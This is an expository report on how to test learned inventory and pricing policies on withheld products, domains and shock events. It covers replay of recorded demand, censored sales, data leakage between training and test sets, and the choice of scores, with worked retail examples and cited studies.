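# Testing learned decision policies on withheld products, domains and shock events

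## Learned decision policies and how withheld data tests them

A decision policy is a rule that maps observations to actions. A shopkeeper who fills the milk shelf to forty cartons every morning is following one. A training algorithm derives a learned decision policy from data, typically by adjusting a neural network until its actions would have turned out well on past cases. Retailers use learned policies to decide how much stock to order, and researchers have trained others to sell airline seats or assign virtual machines to servers in a data centre.

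A policy's score on its training cases is weak evidence that it will do well on new ones, because the training algorithm chose the policy for that score. Evaluators therefore withhold some data from both training and the choice between candidate policies, and use it only for the final test. Much of the literature calls this data "held out". Evaluators can withhold random days, whole products, whole industries, some of the inputs, or the weeks around a disaster, and a good score means something different in each case.

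A retailer might sell 3,000 products, from strawberries to sofas. Each product is an entity, meaning a single thing with its own identity in the data. In other work, the entities are patients, stores or websites. The retailer identifies each product by its SKU (stock-keeping unit), and people in the trade often call the product itself a "SKU".

A domain is a group of entities, or of tasks, that the evaluator assumes to share a way of generating data. Fresh food could be one domain, because demand swings with the weather and unsold stock rots. Furniture could be another, since it has few sales, takes a long time to deliver and doesn't rot. The retailer has no verified list of domains, so two sensible analysts could disagree about which one frozen peas belong to.

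The policy's feature set is the list of input variables it receives in a given domain. For strawberries, these might be last week's sales, the discount, the remaining shelf life and the rain forecast. For sofas, the supplier's delivery time replaces shelf life. A shock event is a rare, abrupt disturbance such as a port strike, a supplier's bankruptcy or a pandemic wave.

*DeepStock* (Xie, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that orders stock for more than a million combinations of product and warehouse at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company. Its inputs include 190 numerical features of each product and its circumstances, such as the category, supplier, profit margin, upcoming promotions and lead time, which is the delay between placing an order and receiving it. The policy also receives the stock on hand and the stock on its way. In one version, the neural network outputs a target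 level, and the policy orders the difference between that target and the total stock on hand and on its way. This rule is called ordering up to a level, and the report uses it below as the simplest possible policy.

Which data the retailer should withhold depends on the claim it wants to make. The claim's target population is the set of entities, domains and conditions that the claim is about. If the retailer wants to know how the policy will handle next year's new yoghurts, the target population is unfamiliar products in a familiar domain, so it needs an in-domain test, which uses new cases from domains that training included. If it is about to buy a chain of garden centres, it needs an out-of-distribution test, which uses data that differ systematically from the training data.

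### What a random split tests

The easiest way to withhold data is at random. The retailer pools a year of records, about 1.1 million product-days, trains on a random 80% and tests on the rest.

If rows are split at random and the row for strawberries on a Tuesday in June falls in the test set, the rows for Monday and Wednesday are probably in the training set, with the same heatwave, the same discount and nearly the same sales. This is a form of leakage, meaning that information about the test cases reaches the policy or its designers before the test. Even without leakage, every test row comes from the same mixture of products, seasons and suppliers as the training rows, so the score estimates how well the policy would do on another draw from that mixture. That estimate is useful, but it doesn't show how the policy would handle new yoghurts, garden centres or port strikes. Even to test the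 policy on new yoghurts, an evaluator has to withhold whole products.

*On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review of evaluation practice, notes that the split determines which form of generalisation an evaluation measures, and that random splits can give optimistic estimates. Direct measurements of that optimism are scarce because they require labelled data from production, where people actually use the model, and benchmarks seldom include any. *ReLaG* (2026) measured it for peptides (short chains of amino acids). A model trained and tested on a random split reached a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and true values, but only 0.74 on production data. The random-split score was higher because 98.4% of the test peptides had a close relative in the training set. When the researchers kept relatives on the same side of the split, test scores were close to production scores.

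We can't use the size of that gap to predict the gap in retail, because it was measured as a correlation for peptides rather than a cost for stock orders. The mechanism should still apply, though, because records of the same product on consecutive days, such as strawberries on Monday and Tuesday, are very closely related.

### Covariate shift and concept shift

Once training and test data do differ, it matters how. Write $x$ for the policy's inputs and $y$ for the outcome that decides whether an action was a good one; for the retailer, $y$ is demand. The joint distribution factors as

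$$P(x, y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x),$$

and either factor can move.

Suppose rain raises a retailer's online vegetable orders by a tenth. An unusually wet summer has far more rainy days than the training data, but customers respond to rain as before. Only $P(x)$ has changed, which is called covariate shift. Now suppose a competitor starts offering free delivery whenever it rains. The forecasts, prices and promotions look the same as last year, but rain now reduces the retailer's orders. $P(y \mid x)$ has changed, which is called concept shift or concept drift.

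*Distributionally Robust Policy Learning under Concept Drifts* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2024) explains why the difference matters for decision policies. A firm can usually observe the inputs in a new setting before it acts there, so it can measure a covariate shift and correct for it, for example by giving rainy days more weight in training. Concept shift doesn't show up in the inputs, so the retailer finds out when the vegetables fail to sell. For that case, the paper proposes choosing the policy with the best worst-case result over all changes in $P(y \mid x)$ up to a chosen size. It attributes concept shift to sudden external shocks, which are among the events this report covers.

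Concept shift, a change in $P(y \mid x)$, seems to be the most common kind of shift in tables of business and social data. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets with 86,000 model configurations and found that shifts in $P(y \mid x)$ were the most prevalent. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) attributes this to missing variables and hidden confounders. A row in a sales table leaves out most of what made people buy, whereas a photograph of a cat shows an annotator enough to label it.

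The competitor's free delivery is a missing variable of this kind. If the retailer added it to the feature set, the same event would appear as an input value absent from training, so part of the concept shift would become covariate shift. The type of shift therefore depends on the feature set as well as on the world. It also means that an evaluator can withhold very unusual data and still test only covariate shift, the easier half of the problem. For instance, withholding all rainy weeks creates a large covariate shift, but a policy could pass that test while the relation between rain and demand stayed stable, then fail the first time the relation changed.

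### Replaying a recorded history

Forecasts are easy to score on withheld data by comparing them with what happened, but policies are harder to score because their actions would have changed what happened. The retailer's records show how things went under the old ordering rule, and the new policy would have ordered something else on most days.

Inventory control can avoid this problem when demand is exogenous, meaning that the policy's actions do not affect it. Any policy would then have faced the recorded demand, so the evaluator can use that record to calculate how a different policy would have performed, a method called replay.

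1. Set the opening stock.
2. Give the policy the information that was available on the first morning, and nothing later.
3. Take the order it produces and add the goods to stock when they would have arrived.
4. Look up that day's demand in the record. Work out sales, leftovers and unmet demand, and charge the costs.
5. Carry the remaining stock into the next day and repeat.

Suppose holding a leftover unit overnight costs 1, each unit of unmet demand costs 10, and orders arrive immediately. Recorded daily demand is 5, 8 and 3 units. Each morning, one candidate policy orders enough to bring stock up to 6 units, and another orders enough to bring it up to 8.

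| Day | Demand | Ordering up to 6 | Cost | Ordering up to 8 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 left over | 1 | 3 left over | 3 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 short | 20 | nothing left, nothing short | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 left over | 3 | 5 left over | 5 |
| Total | | | 24 | | 8 |

Neither policy has to be the one the retailer used on those three days. The evaluator could test a thousand others on the same days without buying any strawberries.

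Sinclair, Frujeri and colleagues (2022), in *Hindsight Learning for MDPs with Exogenous Inputs*, give the formal version. They divide the state of the system into a part $x_t$ that actions influence, such as the stock level, and a sequence of outside inputs $\xi_t$, such as demand. After an action $a_t$, the next state follows from a rule $f$ (which may also use the inputs observed so far):

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, a_t, \xi_t).$$

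The evaluator knows $f$ and the reward formula, and lacks only the probability distribution that produces the outside inputs. Given a recorded sequence of those inputs, the evaluator can simulate any policy and compute its return. Evaluators can therefore withhold recorded sequences as they would withhold rows in an ordinary prediction problem. They can't do this in other kinds of reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), because a log collected under one policy may not include the situations that another policy would create.

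The best-known large application is at Amazon. Madeka, Torkkola and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Inventory Management*, treat demand, lead times, purchase costs and even selling prices as exogenous. Prices may look like an odd member of that list, as the retailer sets them, but the argument is that Amazon matches competitors' prices, so price moves come largely from outside. Under this assumption they prove a bound on how far replay can mislead. Let $J(\theta)$ be the true average value per product of policy $\theta$ over $T$ periods, and $\hat J(\theta)$ its value in replay over $N$ products. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy in a finite set of $K$ candidates satisfies

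$$|J(\theta) - \hat J(\theta)| \le (R^{\max} - R^{\min})\,T\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(2K/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $R^{\max}$ and $R^{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards in one period. Four times as many products halve the bound, while adding candidate policies loosens it only slowly.

This result is encouraging for a study of 80,000 products like this one. But the proof requires the products' histories to be independent of one another, and a port strike affects thousands of products in the same week. For a claim about strikes, 80,000 products exposed to the same strike are much closer to one observation than to 80,000.

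Replay also simplifies how supply works. In the Amazon simulator, suppliers always deliver the full quantity, orders have no size limits, and lead times are drawn from a forecast instead of the actual delays. A footnote warns that systematic departures from reality could make the measured improvements meaningless. If real suppliers often deliver short, replay undervalues a policy that habitually buys too much, because the extra stock would help cover the shortfalls. A live trial is the best way to address such worries. Madeka and colleagues ran one, and the policy picked in replay held up. Over 26 weeks, they randomly assigned 10,000 products to either the learned policy or the existing system. The learned policy held about 12% less inventory (plus or minus 6 percentage points), with no statistically detectable change in revenue.

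### Demand that the records miss

Replay requires demand data, but shops record sales. Once an item sells out, further demand goes unrecorded, so recorded sales equal the smaller of demand and stock.

This can reverse a comparison. If the retailer in the earlier example, with demands of 5, 8 and 3, had been stocking 6 a day, its records would show sales of 5, 6 and 3. Replayed on those sales, ordering up to 6 costs 1 + 0 + 3 = 4, and ordering up to 8 costs 3 + 2 + 5 = 10. Ordering up to 6 now looks much better, though on true demand it costs three times as much. The only reason to hold more stock was the two customers who went unserved on the second day, and the sales records omit them because the old policy stocked too little to serve them.

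Sales understate demand when a shop runs out of stock. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop that runs out of strawberries at 11 in the morning, having sold 100 when customers wanted 200. Its dataset contains hourly stock records for 863 perishable products in 898 stores in China. Fewer than 2% of items are out of stock after the morning restocking, but 26% are by eight in the evening. Forecasts from the raw sales underestimated demand by 7.37% overall, and reconstructing the missing demand brought that bias close to zero. True demand during stockouts can't be observed, so Wang, Gu and colleagues tested the reconstruction by hiding sales from hours when goods were in stock and trying to recover them.

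The 7% average understates the problem because shelves empty when demand is high, which is when policies differ most. The same paper notes that the widely used public sales datasets, including M5 (from Walmart) and Favorita (from a grocery chain in Ecuador), have no stockout labels, so a zero in those records can mean either that nobody wanted the product or that it was out of stock.

Firms with richer data can estimate some of the demand that stockouts hide. Amazon counts views of a product's page even while the product is unavailable. Madeka and colleagues multiply the views without stock by the rate at which views normally turn into purchases, then add the result to recorded demand. If 400 views with stock available led to 20 purchases, another 100 views without stock add an estimated 5. At Alibaba, Xie and colleagues extrapolate from the time at which the product ran out. They don't publish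 a formula, but the simplest version would be proportional, so if six units sold out three-quarters of the way through the day, estimated demand for the full day would be eight. That would recover demand on the second day of the example exactly if customers arrived evenly. But weekday orders in the Chinese grocery data peak at nine in the morning and four in the afternoon, so a careful extrapolation has to account for how orders usually vary over the day.

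Withholding products or domains doesn't help with any of this, because the withheld histories come from the same tills and have the same gaps. An evaluator who corrects the training data but not the test data will reward policies that reproduce past shortages.

### Demand that responds to the policy

When demand data is missing, a true value still exists, and the problem is measuring it. A more serious problem arises when the exogeneity assumption itself is false. Sinclair and colleagues claim only that it holds "to a first-order approximation".

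Customers who find the shelf empty a few times start to shop elsewhere, so today's shortage lowers next month's demand. *gym-invmgmt* (Barati and Hu, 2026), a simulated benchmark for inventory methods, models this with a goodwill factor that multiplies average demand. The factor falls by 10% in each period with any unmet demand and rises by 1% in every other period, with a floor of 0.2 and a cap of 2. Recovering from one period with a stockout takes about eleven without, so a policy has to avoid stockouts in at least 91.37% of periods to keep goodwill from drifting down towards the floor.

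Replaying recorded demand does not show how a policy's stocking levels would change later demand. If the record comes from years of high stock, a policy that stocks less is charged for each lost sale on the day, but demand does not fall afterwards because the record reflects goodwill earned under the earlier policy. Replay therefore overstates the performance of the low-stock policy. If the record comes from a period of low stock, replay understates the performance of a policy that stocks more, because the record leaves out the customers it would have won back.

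The benchmark's strongest planner draws up a tree of possible future demands each period and optimises over the whole tree. Its "blind" version estimates demand from past observations, while its "informed" version receives the benchmark's own model of average demand. Over eight goodwill scenarios, the blind version averaged 57.9% of the profit of an oracle (a reference planner with access to the future), and the informed version averaged 89.1%. Most of this gap reflects the value of knowing the demand model rather than the effect of ignoring goodwill, since the gap was even wider, at 61% against 99%, in the ten scenarios where demand changed over time without any goodwill effect. The informed planner's fall from 99% to 89% is a better indication of goodwill's effect, but even that comparison is loose, because under goodwill the oracle is a search procedure with no guarantee of finding the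 best plan.

Demand also stops being exogenous when a policy affects delivery speed. *Outbound Modeling for Inventory Management* (Savorgnan, Ghai and colleagues, 2025) considers the case where Amazon's policy decides where to put stock as well as how much to buy. Suppose ten units are in New York and none in Los Angeles, and four customers in Los Angeles place orders. The goods cross the country at high cost, leaving six units in New York. If each city had five units, the same orders would ship locally, leaving five in New York and one in Los Angeles. The historical record covers only the first arrangement. Moving the stock would also change demand, because customers are more likely to buy when they see a faster delivery date. Savorgnan and colleagues therefore replay individual page views, estimate how each visitor would have responded to the new delivery date, and pass the resulting orders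 to the company's real fulfilment software.

Whether replay is trustworthy thus depends on the decision. Exogenous demand is a reasonable approximation when deciding how much of a product to buy in a country, and the Amazon trial supports it, but it is plainly not reasonable when deciding where to place the stock. For service levels over several years, the loyalty effect deserves more attention than most inventory papers give it. *Neural Inventory Control in Networks via Hindsight Differentiable Policy Optimization* (Alvo, Russo and Kanoria, 2023) describes exogenous demand and lead times as the standard assumption in the literature.

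### Choosing a score

Even if the replay is sound and gives a cost for each withheld product, the retailer still has to judge the policy from these costs, and the usual methods can lead to different conclusions.

The most direct score is the cost reduction against a baseline, a simpler policy tuned on the same data. If the baseline costs $C_b$ and the learned policy costs $C_p$, the reduction is $(C_b - C_p)/C_b$. This score is less informative when the baseline is poorly tuned. In the three-day example, a policy that orders up to 8 reduces cost by 16/24, or 67%, against a baseline that orders up to 6. But a shortage costs ten times as much as a leftover, so a baseline tuned on similar days would also order up to 8, and the reduction would be zero.

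Researchers can also compare the policy with the hindsight optimum, the result of an oracle that knows the whole future. In the example, the oracle orders exactly 5, 8 and 3 and incurs no costs, so a ratio of costs would divide by zero. Researchers generally report the policy's profit as a share of the oracle's instead. If each unit sold earns 5 before the other costs, and the supplier takes back final leftovers at cost, the oracle earns 80. Ordering up to 8 earns 72 (90%), and ordering up to 6 earns 46 (57.5%).

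No one should expect a policy to earn 100% of the oracle's profit, because the oracle knows future demand. If demand is equally likely to be 3, 5 or 8 each day and nothing predicts which, ordering up to 8 is the best any real policy can do, and it earns 90% of the oracle's profit on average. The best attainable share varies between domains, which makes results on withheld domains hard to compare. A share of 60% in an erratic domain may be closer to the best attainable result than 80% in a predictable one. The share can also be negative when a policy loses money, as one learned policy in Barati and Hu's benchmark did on average in the scenarios with stable demand.

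The results also depend on the test's set-up. In the Amazon replay, the learned policy earned 79.3% of the oracle's reward and the newsvendor policy, a standard textbook rule, earned 65.5% when both began with the stock that the newsvendor policy would have left behind. When both began with empty warehouses, the figures were 58.4% and 29.3%. Changing only the opening stock took the learned policy from earning about a fifth more than the newsvendor policy to earning about twice as much.

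For a few problems, researchers can calculate the true optimum, the best result possible without foresight, so they don't need to compare a learned policy with one that knows the future. Alvo and colleagues used four such problems and found that their learned policies came within 0.35% of the optimum in each. Real data normally has no known optimum, so for a test on the Favorita sales they compared their policies with tuned heuristics instead.

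Practical constraints lead companies to use other measures. Xie and colleagues point out that Alibaba cannot observe unmet demand or reliably price it, so the company scores policies on the share of days that end with no stock and on turnover time (average leftover stock divided by average daily sales). Both are easy to observe in a real warehouse, but they produce an odd result on the three-day example.

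| Score | Ordering up to 6 | Ordering up to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 24 | 8 |
| Share of the oracle's profit | 57.5% | 90% |
| Days ending with no stock | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Turnover time | 0.29 days | 0.50 days |

Both policies end the second day with no strawberries on the shelf, so they get the same stockout score, even though one turned away two customers and the other served everyone. The policy that stocked less then scores better on turnover. Such coincidences should matter less over thousands of products and ninety days, but the stockout measure still doesn't count how many customers were turned away.

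The last measure is the success rate, the share of test cases in which the policy reaches its goal or beats the best baseline. It is easy to understand and can be used across cases with very different cost scales, but it does not show how large each win is. Researchers therefore tend to report an average improvement with it, as *InvEvolve* (2026) does for inventory policies that a language model wrote, and the reader has to check which cases that average includes.

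Suppose the retailer tests the policy on five withheld products, and it cuts costs by 20% on four of them but raises them by 50% on the fifth. The success rate is 80% and the average saving over the successes is 20%, but the average saving over all five products is (4 × 20 − 50)/5 = 6%. The average over successes would still be 20% if the policy had raised costs on the fifth product by 500%, because it leaves out the failures that a test on unfamiliar products is meant to find. These failures can also be more extreme than the successes, since a cost can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit.

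Even the 6% average saving gives every product the same weight. If the four successes each cost 100 under the baseline and the failure cost 400, the policy raises the retailer's total cost by 15%, from 800 to 920, despite lowering costs on four of the five products.

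## Withholding products and other entities

To test a policy on new yoghurts, an evaluator picks some yoghurts, sends every record of them to the test set, and trains on the rest. Write $e(i)$ for the entity that record $i$ belongs to. The rule is that no entity appears on both sides:

$$\{e(i) : i \in \text{training}\} \cap \{e(j) : j \in \text{test}\} = \varnothing.$$

The constants used to rescale inputs are also part of training, which is easy to forget. For one of the algorithms in the Amazon study, Madeka and colleagues rescaled each input by the product's average and spread. A withheld product has no training weeks to average over, so an evaluator would have to drop this step or base it on any history the product had before the test began.

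Suppose a shop has four weeks of records for four products, and an evaluator wants to withhold a quarter of the records. In the table, R marks the records that a random split by record might withhold, D those that a split by date withholds, and P those that a split by product withholds.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | | R | | D |
| Yoghurt | R | | | D |
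| Frozen peas | | | R | D |
| Cream | P | P | P | R, P, D |

Splitting by record tests whether the policy can fill a gap in the history of a product in the training data, which hardly any retailer needs to know. Splitting by date tests how the policy will do next month on the products it already handles. Splitting by product tests how it would have done on a new product during the weeks covered by the training data. Strawberries in the training set and cream in the test set went through the same heatwave, so shared dates still link the two sets, a problem that matters most for shock events.

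A retailer that plans to launch a product next month needs a test in which both the product and the period are new to the policy. In the example, only cream in week 4 qualifies, and the policy may train only on the other three products in the first three weeks. With a fifth of the products and a fifth of the weeks withheld, 64% of the records remain for training and 4% are new in both respects. The evaluator can use the remaining 32% to score known products in new weeks and new products in known weeks separately, and see which kind of novelty reduces performance more.

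The policy can still use a withheld product's past sales during the test. Most inventory policies take recent sales as an input, and a shop would have those sales on the morning of the decision. But the length of that history limits what the test can show. If the cream has sixteen weeks of sales before its first test decision, the score doesn't measure how the policy performs on launch day. The Amazon policy multiplies the network's output by the product's average recent demand, or by 1 if that average is below 1, so every product has a multiplier of 1 on launch day, however well it later sells. An evaluator who cares about launches should start the replay with an empty sales history.

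The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one entity. Alvo and colleagues drew 32,768 sales series from the Favorita grocery data, each for one product in one store. The chain sells a little over 4,000 products, so there are about eight series per product. If an evaluator withheld a random fifth of the series, the chance that a withheld series' product did not appear in training at all would be about $0.2^7$, or one in 78,000. The evaluator has to withhold a product in every store to support a claim about new products, and everything a store sells to support a claim about new stores.

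### The dispute over splitting by person

The best-known measurements of how the choice of what to withhold affects a score come from medicine, where the entities are patients. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) argued that the split should match the intended use. By their argument, researchers should withhold whole patients if the model will diagnose new people, later records of the same patients if it will follow known ones, and whole hospitals if it will be moved to another hospital.

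One study compared splitting records at random with withholding whole people, using motion-sensor data from the smartphones of 30 people. A model labeled each 2.56-second stretch as sitting, standing, lying down, walking, or going up or down stairs. With random splits, it got about 2% wrong, even when the data came from only two people. When whole people were withheld, the error fell from 27% with one person to train on to 9% with fifteen and about 7% with twenty-nine.

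A toy example in the paper explains the gap. Two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person has ten records. Walking speed is a poor guide to who is ill, and a model tested on withheld people is right about half the time. But with a random split, a test record at 0.4 matches about nine training records at 0.4, all from the same healthy person, and the model scores 100%. Walking speed identifies each person even though the data has no name column, so deleting the ID column doesn't remove the need to split by entity.

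Saeb and colleagues also built a simulation in which they could vary how recognisable people were. Apart from a small term for the whole population, each reading is

$$0.5\,\beta + b\,u + c\,v,$$

where $\beta$ is 1 for patients and −1 for healthy people, $u$ is a personal quirk that stays the same in all of a person's records, and $v$ varies from record to record. Each record has ten features, each with its own quirk. Illness shifts every feature by 1, which adds up to a distance of $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.2$ over all ten. If $b = 1$, the quirks of two people typically differ by $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.5$. It is then easier to tell who someone is than whether they are ill. Saeb and colleagues tested each trained model on ten fresh people to find its true error. Withholding people gave an estimate close to the truth, and splitting by record gave one that was far too low, especially when there were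 few people to tell apart.

Two of the paper's reviewers published their reservations alongside it. In Little, Varoquaux and colleagues (2017), *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al*, Max Little argues that splitting by person can itself mislead. If each record comes from picking a person at random and then taking a reading from that person's own distribution, the records are independent draws from a single mixture, and a random split produces two samples of that mixture. A split by person produces samples from two different distributions, because one person's readings may be unlike anyone else's. In a real clinical dataset, Little found this mismatch for every person on the feature shown, while successive readings from the same person had an average correlation of only 0.06. On this view, splitting by person introduces a mismatch to correct a dependence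 that the data doesn't have.

I.i.d. sampling from a mixture is a fair description if the next record will come from someone already in the data. A clinic that diagnoses strangers will meet people who aren't in the mixture yet, and for that clinic the mismatch is the thing to measure. The low correlation doesn't settle the matter either. It describes how readings vary around a person's own average, and the average is what a model can memorise. In the simulation above, readings vary independently around each person's average, so successive readings from one person have a correlation of zero. But if we compare across people, two readings from the same person have a correlation of

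$$\frac{0.5^2 + b^2}{0.5^2 + b^2 + c^2} = \frac{1.25}{2.25} \approx 0.56$$

when $b = c = 1$. So both sides can be right about their own calculation, and they differ on whether to treat the set of people as fixed. For a retailer, that is the difference between next week's orders for the current range and orders for products it doesn't stock yet.

Little's argument about the limits of splitting by person is more persuasive. If all the healthy people in a dataset are younger than the patients, a model can detect age instead of illness and still do well on withheld people. The same could happen in a shop. If every short-lived product in the data comes from one supplier that delivers daily, a policy can learn to place small orders for that supplier's brand. It will pass a test on the brand's withheld products but fail when the supplier starts delivering weekly.

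Little also suspects that some of the gap between the two splits is underfitting, because removing a person removes part of the pattern that the model needs. The smartphone results are consistent with that, since the error was still falling as the number of training people rose from fifteen to twenty-nine. Some of the remaining gap between 7% and 2% therefore probably reflects a shortage of people rather than recognition. Underfitting of this kind matters a lot for a study of ten products and much less for a retailer that withholds 600 out of 3,000.

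Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, agrees with Saeb and colleagues' main point that a method for new patients needs to be tested on new patients. But Varoquaux warns against withholding one person at a time, which is common in medical research, because a single case gives a poor measure of error. The usual advice is to withhold 10% to 20% of the data and repeat the split many times.

Little suggests running both splits and investigating any unexpected gap. That seems right to me as a diagnostic, provided the evaluator still reports the score on withheld entities when the claim is about new entities.

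Researchers still split data both by record and by participant. Saeb and colleagues reviewed studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes, and almost half had split by record. *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, a more recent systematic review, describes two studies that pooled all participants' records and split them at random, and another that withheld one participant at a time.

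### How identity gets across the split

An evaluator can follow the rule exactly and still have the same product on both sides of the split, because the rule relies on entity labels, which retailers don't design for this purpose.

A retailer may give a relaunched product a new SKU, so that one product appears as two, or give a discontinued product's SKU to a different product. Reusing SKUs does the most harm in a split by date when the policy uses a learned embedding, a list of numbers that the network learns for each SKU. If SKU 4417 was a slow-selling jam in training and is a popular hummus in the test, the policy starts from what it learned about jam. To catch both problems, the evaluator can match products on barcodes or suppliers' item numbers, and look for SKUs whose description changes after a long gap in sales.

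Embeddings cause a different problem when the evaluator withholds products properly. Training never updates the embedding of a withheld product's code, so it keeps its random initial values, and the policy may do badly for a reason unrelated to the product. One remedy is to leave the code out of the inputs. Another is to assign an "unknown product" code to randomly chosen products during part of training, so that the policy learns to act without knowing which product it is handling.

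Product variants are probably the most common source of leakage in retail. The same trousers in navy and black have two SKUs, with the same cut, price and promotions. Suppose an evaluator randomly assigns 60 of 100 SKUs to training and 40 to the test. If a withheld SKU has one variant in another colour, that variant is in training with probability 60/99, or 61%. If it has two, the probability that at least one is in training is 85%. Many catalogues have a field for the parent product, so the evaluator can prevent this leakage by grouping SKUs by parent before splitting.

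Where there is no such field, the evaluator has to search for near-duplicates by comparing each withheld product with every training product on its description, photograph and sales curve. Moving all close matches to the same side of the split can group too many products together, because matches form chains. Whole milk resembles semi-skimmed, which resembles skimmed, which resembles oat milk, so a loose threshold can put half the dairy products into one group. It may be more useful to leave the split alone and report separate scores for withheld products with and without a close relative in training. A close relative isn't always a leak. If next year's yoghurts will mostly be new flavours of this year's, withheld products with close relatives are representative of the target population, and removing them would make the test too hard.

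Overlapping windows are a more mechanical problem. Forecasters and policy designers often cut a long sales series into short training examples, such as sixteen-week windows that each start one week after the last. Neighbouring windows then share fifteen weeks. If someone withholds a random fifth of the windows, about 96% of the withheld ones will have at least one immediate neighbour in training. Assigning each whole series to training or test before cutting it into windows avoids this. In a split by date, the evaluator should check that every outcome used in training comes before the first test outcome, but the test inputs may include earlier weeks. Alvo and colleagues, for example, start scoring in week 121 and give the policy the sales of weeks 105 to 120, which also appear in training. This is fine because a shop would know those sales by then.

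Proxies are ordinary inputs that reveal identity, as walking speed did. A price of 3.49 and a shelf life of four days may be enough to identify one product in a shop. If the data are split by record or by date, the policy can use these inputs to recall how that product behaved. If the data are split by product, the policy has nothing to recall unless the training set contains a nearly identical product or the training and test sets share a larger entity, such as a store.

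Location is often the entity to withhold. For example, developers of a model that draws road lanes from a car's camera images could split the recordings by drive, with a drive in March used for training and one in June for testing. If both drives pass the same junction, the model can recognise the petrol station on the corner and recall the lanes instead of inferring them from the images. The developers should therefore withhold whole areas and measure how far each test position is from the nearest training position.

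To check for proxies, the evaluator can train a classifier to predict the product from the policy's inputs alone. With 3,000 equally common products, guessing would succeed 0.03% of the time, so an accuracy of 60% would mean that the inputs identify most products. High accuracy isn't necessarily a problem, since a short shelf life, for example, helps identify a product but is also a good reason to order less of it. Running the classifier on the withheld products is more informative. If it predicts the same training product for nearly all the records of one withheld cream, the evaluator has probably found a duplicate.

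The evaluator can mask product names and brands in text inputs and run the test again. A large drop in the score suggests that the policy relied on them, though some of the drop may be legitimate, because a word like "organic" also helps predict demand. Substituting the name of another product from the same category helps to distinguish this legitimate use from reliance on the product's identity. Masking matters more for policies built on language models, which may have learned about a product in pretraining even if the evaluator withheld all its sales records.

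### What inventory and pricing studies withhold

The main inventory studies on real sales withhold dates but not products. Madeka and colleagues used weekly data from April 2017 to August 2019, training on the first 104 weeks and testing on the last 19, with the same products throughout. The inputs include the brand, the product group and features of the description, which give the policy plenty of information to recognise a product. This isn't a problem for Amazon's immediate purpose, because most of next month's orders are for products it already sells. But the result is evidence about later weeks, not new products, and the test weeks are fairly easy because they don't include Christmas. The live trial doesn't show how the policy performs on new products either, because it reports one overall result without separating them from old ones.

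Alvo and colleagues did much the same with the Favorita series. They trained and selected models on weeks 17 to 120, then evaluated on weeks 121 to 170. Their policy earned up to 22% more than the best of the textbook-style rules they compared it with. They gave the network only recent demand, orders, deliveries, costs and the time until Christmas, without product names or categories. The network therefore had fewer ways to recognise a product, although a distinctive sales history could still identify one.

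Withholding products is easy in simulation. Maggiar, Eisenach and colleagues (2025), in *Structure-Informed Deep Reinforcement Learning for Inventory Management*, trained a policy on 40,000 invented products and tested it on 100,000 others. Each training product had its own costs and a single demand history, as a real one would. They contrast this with the usual practice of training on many simulated histories of one product and testing on more histories of the same product. In the simplest problem, with immediate delivery, their policy came within about 0.4% of the optimal rule, even though the optimal rule used each product's true demand distribution and the policy saw only the last 32 periods of demand. Such a test has no duplicates, reused codes or revealing names. However, the same formula generated the training and test products, so the test included no new kinds of product.

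The same paper also has an experiment on the Favorita data, but it withholds dates and not products. Maggiar and colleagues trained policies on between 100 and 10,000 series from 2013 and tested them on 30,000 series from 2014 onwards. The dataset holds only about 33,000 series, so at least 7,000 of the 10,000 series in the largest training set must also be in the test set.

The overlap also grows with the training set. With 100 training series, at most one test series in 300 is familiar, and with 10,000, between a quarter and a third are. Using these results to judge how much extra training products help would therefore mix their benefit with the effect of the overlap. Maggiar and colleagues tested whether it helps to penalise policies that break known rules of good ordering, such as the rule that orders should be smaller when stock is higher. The overlap distorts that comparison less, because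 they trained policies with and without the penalty at each training-set size.

For a test that withholds real products, we have to turn to pricing research. In *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, Huang and Wang (2026) predict daily demand for trousers at the clothing chain H&M. A language model, GPT-5-mini, is given a product's description and photograph and estimates how likely each of 50 typical customers is to buy it at each price. Huang and Wang used 60 products to fit weights that turn these estimates into a prediction of total demand, then tested the predictions on 40 other products. They averaged the results over ten random splits. On a measure of the distance between predicted and actual demand, where lower is better, their best version scored 0.94, compared with 0.99 for a model that used numerical summaries of the text and photographs and 1.19 for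 a simple bell-curve model. All 100 products come from the same year of sales, so the test does not withhold dates.

Huang and Wang split products at random and describe no step to keep the colours of one style together. Their example is a pair of light blue skinny jeans, and a darker pair of the same style could be on the other side of the split. I doubt that this inflates their method's results much, because it fits only about fifty weights and a handful of other numbers, all shared by every product, and so has little capacity to memorise any one of them. The rival model fits a coefficient to every element of its product summaries and could benefit more from near-identical products, so leakage might even have narrowed the gap between the two methods.

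The choice of products is a bigger limitation. Huang and Wang took the 100 bestsellers among trousers that had sold at five or more prices, and nobody can know on launch day whether a new pair will be among them.

Huang and Wang's pricing test is weaker evidence, because shops have no record of what they would have sold at prices they never charged. Huang and Wang fitted a model to 60 products, treated it as the truth, and used it to generate artificial sales for 25 more. They then fitted a second model of the same type to those sales and used it to choose prices for the last 15 products. With fewer than three artificial records per product, the chosen prices earned over 90% of the best possible revenue. But the score doesn't use the real sales of the 15 withheld products. It measures how quickly a model can recover another model of the same type, so withholding products adds little to the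 test.

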